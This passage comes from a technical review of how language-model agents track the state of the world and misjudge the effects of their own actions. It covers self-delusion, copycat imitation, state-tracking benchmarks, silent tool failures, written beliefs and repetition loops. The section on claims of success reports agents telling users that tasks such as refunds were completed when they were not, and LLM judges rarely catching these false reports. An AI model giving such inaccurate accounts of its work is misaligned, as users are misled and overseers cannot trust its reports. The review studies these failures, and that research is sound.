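Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own outputs. According to Douglas and colleagues' argument, this should reduce delusions about facts that affect the reward. If a program fails its tests because the model guessed the name of a function, the model can learn that its guesses are unreliable. The reward provides no such correction if nobody checks who wrote the paper. Training only on expert demonstrations provides none either. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that an agent trained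 this way never observes what happens when it takes an action the expert would not have taken.

A model must distinguish its own text from others' text before it can discount its own guesses. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next word while reading different texts. Models trained to act as assistants were less uncertain when reading their own responses than when reading similar responses by other models. The base model they tested, which had learned only to predict text, showed no difference. In OLMo-3, the difference first appeared after training on example responses, and reinforcement learning widened it.

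These models recognised their own text in some sense, but the recognition made them more confident. A model that has already settled on a topic has good reason to be more certain of its next words, so this added confidence doesn't prove self-delusion. G. and Lindsey measured uncertainty about words, not about hidden facts, and did not test agents whose own text alternates with files and command output.

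Some models can also report whether an earlier output was theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the word "bread" as the answer of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the model later said the word was an accident. When they also added a pattern representing "bread" to its activations from before the answer, it accepted the word as intended. This ability would help an agent tell which actions were its own, but not whether it had any evidence when it chose them, since a guess can be intentional.

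The test closest to self-delusion is *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which a model's correction rate falls when the error is in its own response instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one.

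Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. This fits the theory well, since a model that learns from polished answers learns that whatever appears in the assistant's response is probably right. However, most of these errors did not concern hidden facts. Some were as simple as a wrong answer to 1 + 1, and the models could usually correct the same errors when the user made them. The models may have lacked the habit of correcting themselves rather than been deluded about the answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

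The results also do not show that reinforcement learning is necessary. Training one model on 5,306 examples containing corrections, which it had not produced itself, reduced its blind spot by 76%. The 64.5% figure also comes from inserted errors. When Tsui put errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to correct.

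An experiment would test Douglas and colleagues' prediction directly if it hid a fact from a language model, let the model guess it, and measured the model's belief in its guess before and after reinforcement learning. None of these experiments does this.

### Copying the last action

An imitator can also repeat its own actions without holding any false belief. In the copycat problem, it learns to predict the expert's next action from the previous one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver waiting at a red light, who brakes at every step until the light turns green and then accelerates at every step. A policy that always repeats the last action predicts every step of the recording correctly except the one when the light changes, but it would never set off if it were driving a real car.

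Wen and colleagues propose that this happens when the expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can recover past actions from its inputs. Two video frames may be enough, because they show whether the car is moving. Earlier researchers noticed that imitators given past frames often predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings better than those given one frame, but drove or moved worse.

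To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine. Imitators were more predictable than experts on all six simulated robot tasks they compared. On a humanoid robot task, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One two-legged robot fell because its knee kept repeating the same movement instead of bending, and some copies of another robot never started moving.

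Their remedy is to train a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features, while training the imitator to make this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the imitator isn't pushed to remove information that the previous and next actions share. It is pushed to remove only the information about the previous action that is useless for choosing the next one.

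Swamy and colleagues treat copying and self-delusion as one "latching effect", since both lead to repetition and both can make an imitator that sees its history perform worse than one that doesn't. But the causes are different. The copycat has learned an imperfect shortcut. The traffic light is visible, and a policy that used it would predict even the recordings slightly better, so better learning from the same data could fix the copying. It could not fix the self-delusion, because the model with the boxes has already learned the recordings perfectly and is still deluded when it acts.

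Not all newer imitators copy their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) repeated the predictability test on diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and found that their actions depended on past actions significantly less than the expert's did. To correct this, the paper proposed training these policies to predict past actions along with future ones.

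An agent can also repeat itself for reasons that have little to do with what its history contains. *MOON* (2026) studies agents that follow written directions through buildings using a camera and often keep going the wrong way after a mistake. Clearing the stored images helped, but most of the harm remained when researchers replaced them with copies of the current view or with random noise, neither of which contains a past action to copy or a past choice to mistake for evidence.

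## How language model agents work out the state from what they did

In self-delusion, an agent misjudges what its actions reveal about their causes. A language model agent also has to work out the effects of its actions, which is dead reckoning in text. For example, it may have to infer from its own delete command that a file is gone. Researchers can test whether a model combines moves correctly in puzzles and games, where every move has a known result. An agent at work also has to allow for the possibility that a command did not have its usual result.

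### Computing a state from a list of moves

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board. Probes could still predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. Othello-GPT had apparently computed something like the state of the board from past moves alone. How it did this was less clear. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues argued that it had learned "a bag of heuristics".

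*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses a simpler problem, a shell game with shuffled objects, to study how models track state. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements and gives the order of the objects after each one. Three objects have 6 possible orders, and five have 120. The five-object version is a useful test because many other problems, such as evaluating a logical expression, reduce to it.

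A transformer can update the order one move at a time, as in the belief update, but only for a limited number of moves in a single pass, because it has a fixed number of layers. If each layer applied one move, a 12-layer network could handle only about 12 moves. Li and colleagues describe a faster alternative, the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring moves before applying them to the order.

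Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, and the moves are to swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two again, and swap the first and last. Applying the moves one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally ABC. The associative algorithm combines the first pair of moves into "take the first object to the end" and the second pair into "take the last object to the front". These cancel out, so the order is still ABC. Each layer doubles the number of moves a summary covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Each summary describes what a block of moves does to any starting order, so the network never has to represent the order halfway through.

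A variant, the parity-associative algorithm, first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which a transformer can do for the whole sequence in a few layers. An even number of swaps leaves only three possible orders of three objects: ABC, BCA and CAB. The network then uses associative steps to narrow the remaining orders down to one.

To find out which algorithm real models use, Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 moves and trained small language models on 90% of them. The length of sequence for which trained probes could predict the final order grew roughly exponentially with each layer, as expected from either algorithm. In some models, a probe could also detect from an early layer whether the number of swaps was odd or even. In others, a probe could detect this only at the last layer or not at all.

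Li and colleagues used activation patching to check that the models relied on this information. They took two sequences that differed only in the first move, ran the model on one, and replaced some of its activations with those from the other. If the answer changed to match the other sequence, the replaced activations had carried the effect of the first move. In deeper layers, they had to replace an exponentially longer stretch from the start of the sequence, because the model had already merged the first move into summaries at later positions. A model that updated the state one move at a time would have produced a different pattern. In the models that used the parity shortcut, replacing activations in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity.

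The models consistently learned one of the two algorithms. Model size had little effect on which one, and sometimes only the order of the training data decided it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained to predict ordinary text, and the parity version if they had not.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy dropped sharply. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did. As sequences got longer, the parity models began to get the order wrong while still correctly identifying odd or even, so the second stage of their procedure failed first. Li and colleagues caution that a matching pattern doesn't prove that a model runs exactly the algorithm they describe. They also leave open whether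 language models track situations in ordinary text in the same way.

The sharp drop suggests that the models had not learned a single rule that works at every length. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) find that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each length, while recurrent networks reuse one update. They also find that writing down intermediate states helps transformers a great deal. One of their tasks is to add as many as 20 numbers and give the remainder after division by 5. A transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote out the running totals after reading all the numbers, but 2 million if it had to produce each total immediately as it read the corresponding number. In the first format, the model can look back at the total it has just written, so each step is a single small addition. When the training examples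 gave only the final answer, transformers learned only the smallest versions of the task.

### Longer games and harder updates

Tracking a game of chess requires the same skill with more pieces. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave the 2024 model GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 real games, cut to lengths between 5 and 50 moves, and asked it to write out the resulting board. They then generated random four-move continuations that were legal on the model's board and checked how many were also legal on the real one. About 60% were legal for the shortest games and 1.5% for the longest. They chose this test over counting correct squares because a board that lacks only a king is more than 98% correct but makes no sense as a position.

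GPT-4o could still almost always produce a legal next move. A player can often find one by knowing about a single piece and the squares around it, so legal play is weak evidence that a model knows the whole board. Failing to write out the board doesn't prove that a model lacks this knowledge, either. Harang and colleagues note that rewording the request or having the model reason step by step could change the results substantially.

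In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) point out that code, unlike chess notation, often doesn't show exactly what each action did. They first turned the shuffling problem into Python sessions in which commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the current order. A small transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on these sessions became less accurate as the prints became rarer. When each command could rearrange all five variables at once, it failed if there was any gap between prints. A version of DeltaNet, a newer type of recurrent network, learned the task and remained accurate on longer sessions.

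In these sessions, the model could see every rearrangement. Siems and colleagues give three reasons why it may not be able to see every change in real code. The program may branch on something the text does not show, such as a random number or the reply from another service. The model may skip a long loop and estimate its result. It may also have to infer an input from an output that several inputs could have produced.

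For example, suppose a program swaps *a* and *b* only if a random number is below 0.5. A reader who sees this line but not the number should give each order a probability of one half. If a later print shows that *a* still has its original value, the probability of no swap rises to 1. This is the predict-and-correct update again, with print statements as the observations. Siems and colleagues show that this update is difficult for linear recurrent networks such as DeltaNet. Each print rules out some states, and the probabilities of the remaining states must then be divided by their sum so that they add to 1. A linear update can't do that division, so the numbers that represent the belief can shrink exponentially towards zero.

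Current commercial models can fail to track the state even when the text shows every update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tests with four levels of difficulty and up to 64,000 variable assignments.

| Level | Example | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4, and x never changes | The only assignment to x |
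| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | The latest assignment to x |
| Updated from itself | x = x + 5 | Every update since x last received a fixed value |
| Copied or swapped | x and y trade values | Updates to x and to any variable it traded with |

At the two easier levels, a model only has to find the right line, which transformers do well. An agent that replaces a settings file faces a problem at the second of these levels. At the two harder levels, the model has to combine many lines, and missing one can make the answer wrong. An agent that repeatedly adds to a counter, or swaps the names of several files, faces these harder problems.

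The tests included four models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well at the two easier levels. At the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). An agent's context can easily grow that long, although most of an ordinary context isn't assignments that affect the answer.

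The design of the network also matters. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained on sequences of at most 256 assignments and tested on sequences of up to 64,000. Networks with recurrent layers stayed accurate, or nearly so, at the first three levels, but transformers did not, even when each variable was assigned a value only once.

### The presumed state

An agent that can run commands can list the files or print the variable instead of relying on this kind of calculation. But it can't check everything after every step, so it often acts on a presumed state, the state that would hold if its actions had the effects it believes they had. In terms of the belief update, the agent predicts an action's effect and then either treats the prediction as fact or corrects it using a misleading report.

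The presumed state can differ from the real one in several ways:

| What happened | What the tool reported | Presumed state | Real state |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email service accepted a message and then lost it | Sent | The customer has the message | The customer has nothing |
| An edit landed in the wrong function | Edit applied | The bug is fixed | The bug remains and another function is damaged |
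| A payment went through but the confirmation got lost | Timed out | The bill is unpaid | The bill is paid |

In the payment example, the agent would have been right to trust its command over the output. In the email and edit examples, the expected effect and the output matched, but both were wrong.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this as a gap between a response channel, which carries information back to the agent, and an effect channel, through which the tool changes the world. A tool is atomic if the agent can always learn from its response exactly what changed. Many real tools are not atomic, because they can time out after the work is done, complete only part of a task, show the result only after a delay, or fail because another program has changed the same data in the meantime.

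**A payment that times out.** Suppose an agent sends a payment of $50 and the request times out. Assume that 2% of requests never reach the bank and always time out. The other 98% go through, but the confirmation gets lost in 4% of those cases. The two ways to get a timeout then have these probabilities:

- paid, but no confirmation: 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.039
- never paid: 0.02

The probability that the payment went through is therefore 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.02) = 0.66. An agent that treats the timeout as a failure and pays again will pay twice in about two-thirds of cases.

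It would do better to check the list of payments first. If the payment is there, the agent has already paid. If it isn't, the list may be out of date. Suppose a completed payment has a 10% chance of not showing yet. The probability that the agent has already paid is then 0.0039 / (0.0039 + 0.02) = 0.16, which is still too high to pay again safely. The agent can wait and check again. If it attached an idempotency key, a label that marks two requests as the same payment, to the first request, it can also repeat the request with the same key, and a bank that supports such keys will pay only once.

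### Checking before trying again

Mansoor and colleagues put these precautions into a wrapper around the agent's tools. When a response is ambiguous, the wrapper checks whether the intended result already exists and repeats the action only if the result seems to be missing. The check has to cover everything the action should have achieved. For example, an invoice's row could be in the table but have the wrong amount.

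They tested the wrapper in a simulation with a small Gemini model and two tasks. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after taking effect, and other faults were also common. The comparison agent retried immediately without checking. Each row of the table covers 25 runs of each agent.

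| Task | Fault level | Success, retry at once | Success, check first | Duplicates, retry at once | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

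Checking first reduced duplicates in all six settings, and by a statistically significant amount in four. The success rates alone did not show most of the problem with invoices, because the retrying agent usually reached the right final state even when it had written something twice.

The comparison agent was easy to beat because it was instructed to retry without checking, so its duplicates don't show how often an agent would make this mistake by itself. The wrapper also resolved the ambiguous cases without showing them to the model. The experiment therefore demonstrates the value of a better harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls and assembles the text it sees next, but doesn't measure how well a model infers the state after a timeout.

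In a separate run of the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions. Retrying immediately succeeded 58% of the time, with duplicates in 42% of runs. Checking first and retrying only if necessary succeeded 72% of the time, with duplicates in 28% of runs. Checking without retrying did best, with 80% success and 20% duplicates, although the difference between the two checking versions could be due to chance. Each retry is another chance for error, and a check that returns out-of-date information can trigger an unnecessary retry.

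### Acting on the wrong target

A check after the action helps little if the agent has no reason to suspect a problem. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) calls a failure clean if the tool rejects the action, so that the agent can try something else, and silent if the action takes effect in the wrong way without an error signal.

Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone inserts a line near the top before the agent makes the edit. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines, and the tool reports success. If the agent had instead quoted the code it wanted to replace, the tool would have found that code in its new position or rejected the edit.

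Althoubi tested this by moving or reindenting code in 224 Python files, then applying 640 edits to them. Althoubi knew the correct result of each edit in advance, so every silent failure could be detected.

| How the edit identifies its target | Succeeded after changes to the file | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
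| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Edits that named a function instead went to the wrong place 12.7% of the time even when the file had not changed, because some files contain two functions with the same name. Approximate matching also became dangerous when one edit changed two separate places, and 39% of those edits were wrong without raising an error.

Tracking a line number is a form of dead reckoning, because the agent must adjust the number for every line added or removed above the target. It can find quoted code by searching the file. If the agent inserted the extra line itself, it can correct the number from its action record. It added one line above the target, so the target is now lines 41 to 53. If another program inserted the line, the agent would have to reread the file to find out. Althoubi's tests applied edits directly, without an agent, so they don't measure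 how often models make this correction.

A second set of tests checked 9,930 shell commands, most of them deliberately broken, before running them. Checking that the program exists and that the syntax is valid caught half of the broken commands and never rejected a good one. Also checking each option against the program's help text caught 95.8% of the broken commands, but rejected 10% of the good ones. Skipping one ambiguous type of option reduced the share of good commands rejected to 7% without missing any more errors.

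Althoubi also built an editing tool that refuses ambiguous matches. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of simple edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching. Whether refusing is better depends on how much harm a silent mistake does, since an agent can usually recover from a refusal. The errors in both sets of tests were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, and all of them were valid, so the rates don't show how often agents fail silently in practice.

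### Claims of success

An agent's final report often shows what state it assumes the world is in. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts cases of false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists.

The main data come from Advani's study of 9,876 runs by eight recent models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (36%), the closing message contained phrases such as "has been cancelled" and no admission of failure. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had, so it was acting on a presumed state.

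False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the phone. This independent check may explain the difference, but Advani treats that as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain in the data with such a check and also differs from the others in other ways.

The count relies on phrase matching, so it could include some agents that accurately reported an action that was wrong for the task, although human labels matched the method's in 91.5% of a sample of 200. Advani therefore repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database. Among 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded an outcome, it recorded "success" in 75.8%. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left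 out agents that always recorded success.

In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent made many calls that read information and few or none that changed anything. An agent that has only looked at a playlist can't have added a song to it. In such cases, the agents could have ruled out success from their action record alone, but they didn't use it.

Other language models were poor at spotting false successes. Advani had five of them judge tau2-bench runs and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best language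 model caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it needed retraining for each new domain.

### Inferring an effect or misreading a report

An agent may falsely claim success because it presumed that its command worked, misread output showing that it had failed, or had no basis for the claim at all. Advani's data can't distinguish these causes, because the agents saw tool outputs throughout and the labels depend only on the final claim and the final state.

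Some studies narrow down why models falsely claim success by controlling what the models see. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives six models a tool output that clearly reports a failure. A model that then claims success has contradicted what it read, so missing evidence can't explain the claim. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), models received requests, such as setting a reminder, for which they had no suitable tool. They claimed to have carried out an action in 8.7% of responses, although they had no command to assume had worked and no output to misread.

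*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) comes closest to testing inference from actions alone. Agents wrote instructions for three-dimensional designs, some in a single attempt and others with tools to measure the result before declaring it finished. In 14.1% of 156 single attempts, the agent declared the design finished when it had produced a valid object that did not meet the specification. With measurement, this fell to 3.2%. The agents that measured could also correct their designs, which raised their success rate from 64.1% to 77.6%, so part of the drop came from better designs, not just from better knowledge of the result.

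The evidence is more ambiguous for agents that move around and handle objects. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examines ten models and finds that between 65% and 88% of their false reports of success came when they had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. An agent might report success in such cases because it assumed its commands had worked or because it misinterpreted what it saw.

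Silent failures also occur in systems in daily use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but error signals repeatedly failed to reach a person in a form they could act on.

### Writing the belief down

An agent's belief would be easier to identify if the agent had to write it down and rely on it when acting. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea. At each step, the model receives its previous belief, its last action and the resulting observation, and writes an updated belief in ordinary language. It then chooses its next action using only the instructions and the updated belief. Kaelbling and colleagues' agent also separates these two steps, but *ABBEL* uses one language model as both the state estimator and the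 policy.

In the word game Wordle, for example, the player guesses a hidden five-letter word and learns which letters are correct. An ABBEL agent keeps a note of which letters it has placed, which it has ruled out and which still need a position. It discards its old guesses and the feedback on them.

Lidayan and colleagues tried this with three models on five tasks: Wordle, a code-breaking game, two question-and-answer guessing games, and diagnosing customers' technical problems. After 20 steps, the beliefs were on average 21% to 52% as long as the full history, depending on the model. But the models often performed worse than they did with the full history. In the worst cases, performance dropped by 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

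This happened because the written beliefs contained errors. Sometimes a model left something out or reasoned incorrectly, for instance by assuming that a code could not contain the same digit twice. Sometimes it recorded an event that had never happened. The mistake then became part of the input to every later update. The agent could not tell its own error from a fact it had observed, like the model that guesses an author's name and then treats it as established. If a later observation contradicted the belief, the agent could correct itself, but by then it had often wasted too many turns. An agent with the full history could go back to the original observations and work out the correct belief.

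Training reduced these errors. Lidayan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a three-character code-breaking game, rewarding it both for solving the game and for writing correct beliefs. They stopped grading a game after its first wrong belief so that the model would not lose reward for later errors caused by the first.

| Agent, after training | Average wrong guesses | Peak length of text in use (tokens) |
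|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 2,050 |
| Written belief, reward for solving the game only | 10.8 | 1,050 |
| Written belief, also graded for correctness | 9.0 | 800 |

Grading a belief for correctness requires a program that can calculate the right belief. Such a program exists for a code-breaking game but not for most work. On a programming task where the agent had to question a simulated user, Lidayan and colleagues instead rewarded beliefs from which the model could reconstruct the latest observation. The agent's code passed 47.9% of tests, compared with 45.5% without this reward and 51.9% when it had the full history.

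We can learn little about dead reckoning from these experiments. In most of the games, the hidden fact is a word, a code or a city that the agent's guesses don't change. A guess only helps the agent interpret the feedback that follows. The agent also receives its last action and the feedback together, so a wrong belief could come from misunderstanding either one. If an agent writes down "the email has been sent" after a command that failed silently, it may see no later evidence that the email wasn't sent.

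## Loops in which past actions breed more of the same

A language model agent may send the same failing command five times in a row. An agent that has written a false belief into its notes may keep acting on it, and a maze agent may follow its usual routes so often that it stops using the signal that tells them apart. Past actions make similar actions more likely in all these cases, but they can do so in different ways:

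- **Copying loop.** The text of a past action is in the model's context and makes the model more likely to write the same text again, whatever the action achieved.
- **Belief loop.** A past action or its recorded result shifts the agent's state estimate, and the new estimate favours the same action. The agent that grew more confident in a lever each time it pulled it was in a belief loop.
- **Training loop.** A settled policy produces uniform experience, and training on that experience settles the policy further, as happened to the PPO agents in the Frozen T-Maze.

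Rewording the context can break a copying loop, and better evidence can break a belief loop. A training loop is in the network's weights, so breaking it requires different data or a different training signal. An agent can also repeat itself without any loop if it forgets that it has tried something, because it may make the same choice when it faces the same situation.

### How recording a failure can backfire

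When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the context so that the model can avoid repeating the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this works for six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

The main measure is the corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, e)

C is the context before the attempt, a is the failed call, e is the error message, and π is the probability that the model writes the call next. A positive gain means that recording the failure made a repeat less likely. If the probability rises from 0.001 before the attempt to 0.02 afterwards, the gain is log 0.001 − log 0.02 = −3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means that recording the failure made a repeat more likely.

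To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral response n, such as "Call recorded", and split the change into two parts:

surface form = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

meaning = log π(a | C, a, e) − log π(a | C, a, n)

The surface-form and meaning terms add up to −G. If the probability with the neutral response were 0.015, surface form would account for 2.7 of the 3.0 nats in the example and meaning for 0.3. In a model that made good use of error messages, the meaning term would be large and negative.

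The models worked in a simulated office with 12 tools for tasks such as managing files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan created the failing calls by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out an argument, so every model faced the same mistakes. The gain averaged −17.4 nats and was negative for all six models and in at least 90% of each model's cases. Spread over the whole call, this makes each token about 2.8 times as likely.

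Gumaan also compared the probability of the failed call with those of the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the total rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. If the models always chose the most likely token, they would write the failed call word for word in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. Nearly all these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which would repeat the call in 27% to 43% of cases. The other three models would do so in 3% or less.

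Surface form accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message also made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, three of the models repaired Python programs and received real error messages. These messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, but the effect of surface form was typically about 60 times as strong.

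In principle, a model might repeat a call because it takes its own choice as evidence that the call is right, which would be a belief loop. An explicit error message should cancel that evidence, but it made little difference. Gumaan tried other changes to the record on two of the models:

| Change to the record | Effect on the log-probability of a repeat (nats) |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 |
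| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| Error message that quotes the call | +0.71 |
| The same call fails a second time | +3.33 |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | −16.37 |
| "Attempt 1 failed" replaces the call | −18.62 |

The first three effects could be due to chance, and almost all of the fourth came from one model. Removing the text of the call had by far the largest effect, and what replaced it hardly mattered. Across all six models, describing the failure instead of quoting the call removed 76% of the backfiring.

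These models are tiny by current standards, and the effect shrank as model size increased, from −23.9 nats in the smallest SmolLM2 model to −13.9 in the largest. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against treating the estimate as a prediction.

### Deleting the failed attempt

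If the text of a failed call is the problem, deleting the whole attempt might be the best solution. Gumaan tested this with one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which carried out 24 office tasks of up to six steps each and always chose the most likely token.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
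| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Described the failure without quoting the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept both and blocked the model from writing the call again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Described the failure and blocked the call | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed call from the agent's context multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. The agent no longer had the call to copy, but its context was now identical to the one in which it had made the mistake. A model that always chooses the most likely token will then repeat the mistake. Random sampling would give it some chance of doing something else.

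Reducing repetition did not make the agent more successful. Blocking exact repeats did not help it find the right call. In one run it kept making the same faulty call, with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Telling the agent not to repeat calls did raise the number of solved tasks, but without clearly reducing repeats, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation. Many of the agent's failures had nothing to do with repetition. In 18% of its actions, for example, it wrote ordinary prose when it should have called a tool.

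### When the record prevents repetition

Larger models can use the record of an action to avoid repeating it. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves through many tool calls. The paper counts a loop when an agent repeats a call with the same arguments and gets the same result.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, chose its next action in 300 of its own histories, with or without the record of its last completed call. It repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it, the opposite of the pattern a copying loop would produce.

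Chen and colleagues then varied the context at 150 points where the agent had looped, and measured how often it chose the looping action.

| What the context contained | Chose the action |
|---|---|
| The history before the agent first took the action | 73.7% |
| The same history, with a note that it had proposed the action but not taken it | 73.9% |
| The same history, with a note that also gave the result | 29.0% |
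| The history up to just after it first took the action | 4.9% |
| The full history | 16.5% |
| The full history without the record of the earlier action | 53.3% |

Mentioning the action did not make the agent more likely to choose it. Knowing the result made the agent much less likely to choose it, and a record of having taken the action made that choice even less likely. The record had its largest effect immediately after the action.

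Model size may explain part of the difference from Gumaan's results, but it probably also matters whether the agent chose the actions itself. Gumaan supplied mistakes that the models would rarely have made themselves, so seeing one gave them a new string to copy. The CodeGym agent had chosen its own calls, and without a record of them it had the same reasons to choose them again. When Gumaan's small agent made its own mistakes, deleting the record also increased repetition.

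A record of past actions did not always prevent loops, however. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of CodeGym tasks with its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older text to save space. Under summarisation, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context in 25.2% of runs. Including a list of past actions in the summaries did not help overall, with loops in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. When a filter refused repeated calls and returned the old result, the agent still proposed a repeat in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the filter.

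Stronger models also looped. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 2.9 times as often when it had summaries instead of its full history. It failed in 48% of runs with loops and 12% of runs without them, although difficult tasks may cause both loops and failures.

### Errors that lead to new errors

A model can continue a pattern of mistakes without repeating any particular one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote down the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

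Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They checked whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited error did not count as a new one. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories affected them no less.

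Copying doesn't easily explain self-conditioning, because the correct total changes from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a likely continuation of its context, and text with many errors is likely to contain more. If so, self-conditioning resembles a belief loop in which the hidden fact is how reliable the writer is. Expecting more errors would be reasonable when reading a stranger's arithmetic, but here it would make the model worse at a task it can do. The experiment shows that past errors cause new ones, but it doesn't show that the model holds a belief about the writer's reliability.

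Earlier mistakes did not lead to more mistakes in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. These models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether none or all of their earlier answers were wrong. The training may have made them aim for the correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and they did not refer back to their previous answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not have the same benefit.

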